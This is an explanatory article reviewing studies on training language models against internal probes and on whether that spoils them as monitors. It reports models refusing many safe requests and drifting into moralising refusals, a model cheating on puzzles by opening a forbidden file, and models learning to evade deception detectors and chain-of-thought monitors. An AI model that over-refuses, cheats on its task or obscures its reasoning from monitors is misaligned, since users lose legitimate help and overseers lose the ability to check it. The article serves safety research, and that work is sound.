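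Training for honesty had fewer side effects. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes fitted to honest and deliberately deceptive answers. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The share of answers that did not contradict the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Utility stayed close to its original level, and the answers were still coherent. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model replied that the fossil evidence shows it did.

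Honesty probes were less reliable on data that differed from the examples used to fit them. Newly fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar examples, but on the MASK answers the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards. Training therefore did little damage to the probe, which already detected lies poorly on MASK.

### The score as a reward

Training can lower a model's average probe score by making harmful answers rarer or by changing the embeddings so that harmful answers score lower. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 70% of the time, with a score of 2, and harmlessly otherwise, with a score of −1. The average score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If the frequency of the harmful answer falls to 10%, the average falls to −0.7. If instead the embeddings change so that the harmful answer also scores −1, the average falls to −1, but the model still writes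 that answer 70% of the time.

Libon and colleagues passed gradients through the score, which directly rewards changing the embeddings. Reinforcement learning can instead treat the score as a fixed number and use it only to make high-scoring text less probable. This still changes the weights and therefore the embeddings, but no gradient pushes the embeddings towards a lower score.

Fel and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same models, data and Kullback–Leibler term as Libon and colleagues. For the reward, they used the difference of means between harmful and safe answers, computed on a frozen copy of the original model. This copy also scored the trained model's text. The table gives harmfulness on JailbreakBench (another set of harmful prompts) and utility relative to the original model.

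| Model and method | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Relative utility | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, probe loss | 0.16 | 98% | 97% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, reward | 0.01 | 80% | 98% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusals, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe loss | 0.19 | 90% | 96% | 0.52 |
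| Llama 3 8B, reward | 0.01 | 86% | 104% | 0.85 |

The reward almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% after training with the probe loss. The reward may cause more refusals than this, because Fel and colleagues considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of these safe requests, and Mistral was exactly at this limit. On safe requests not used to select checkpoints, Mistral answered 67% after training with the reward and 91% after training with the probe loss.

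The reward's advantage in reducing harm may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The probe loss in the table uses one score per token, while Libon and colleagues got their best results with 16 probes. Those results on ClearHarm, 0.01 and 0.05, are close to the 0.01 and 0.03 that Fel and colleagues measured with the reward, though this comparison is rough because the two studies selected their checkpoints differently. Fel and colleagues also tried more combinations of settings for the reward than for the probe loss, with one run for each.

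The evidence on monitoring is stronger. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used for training. A newly fitted linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe was used as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, so the choice of direction does not explain the difference. Adding a hinge loss to a training run without gradients through the score lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

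These drops also show that the embeddings did not all shift in the same way, since a uniform shift would not change the AUROC. In a longer run of 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes could still distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task, with three runs per method. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve number puzzles when it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100%. Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the model learned to solve at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the probe, but only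 to between 87% and 90% when they did not.

The answers can still get worse when the scoring model is frozen. When Fel and colleagues continued the harmfulness training for longer, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores.

### The dispute over training on monitoring signals

A probe used to train a model may stop being useful for checking it. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argued that developers should never train an AI with the tools they use to analyse how it works. Long's *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the argument that such training teaches the AI to obscure its thinking, leaving developers unable to see it when they most need to.

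The best argument for this rule is that developers need a held-out test. If a model stops behaving badly after training on its outputs, developers can still examine its internals to see whether the improvement is real. If they have trained on the internals too and a probe finds nothing wrong, the model may have improved or the probe may have stopped working. The fixed probes used by Libon and colleagues failed in this way.

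Evasion can also arise in more realistic settings. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by hard-coding the expected test results. When trained against a deception detector, some models stayed honest and others learned to evade it. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* cites a similar finding about the reasoning that models write out before answering. Using a monitor of this reasoning as a reward made the reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

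Opponents of the rule reply that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, sees no reason in principle to allow such measures when they are based on outputs but forbid them when they are based on internals. Some goals may be much easier to specify using internals, such as those that depend on whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that current tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test. If they are not, the rule would protect a test that developers do not yet have.

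Goodfire, the company where Fel and colleagues work, has a commercial interest in such training. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) concedes that simple training against a probe fails, but argues that developers can use one set of tools for training and another for testing. Probes that need little compute could guide training, and slower, more thorough methods could examine the finished model. However, the essay acknowledges that the most successful tools rely on shared assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one may defeat others.

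*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers may use the training but must run their evaluations on the model from before it. These evaluations stay independent of the training but cannot detect problems it introduces.

Several of the disagreements are empirical, and the results so far are mixed. Nanda worried most about refitting probes during training, because this might eventually make a concept impossible to probe. That has not happened in the experiments on harmfulness and honesty, although they lasted at most a few hundred updates. A commenter on Nanda's essay guessed that rewards would do more damage than gradients, since a model might learn to evade many probes at once, but Fel and colleagues found that gradients did more damage.

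The type of training also matters. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that probes stayed usable when they guided training on preferences between answers, but that developers otherwise had to retrain them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that even preference training can make a model either more honest or better at evading the lie detector. Their detector relied partly on superficial features of the text, so a model could pass it without becoming more honest.

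Much of the reassuring evidence in these studies comes from probes fitted after training, which require labelled examples. A person or another model can easily label harmful text by reading it, but labels are much harder to get for a lie that nobody can check or a hidden motive behind an acceptable answer. In such cases, the original probe may be the only monitor available. Keeping gradients out of its score is then more valuable than being able to refit the probe, but no experiment has yet tested this approach on deception that people cannot recognise from the output.
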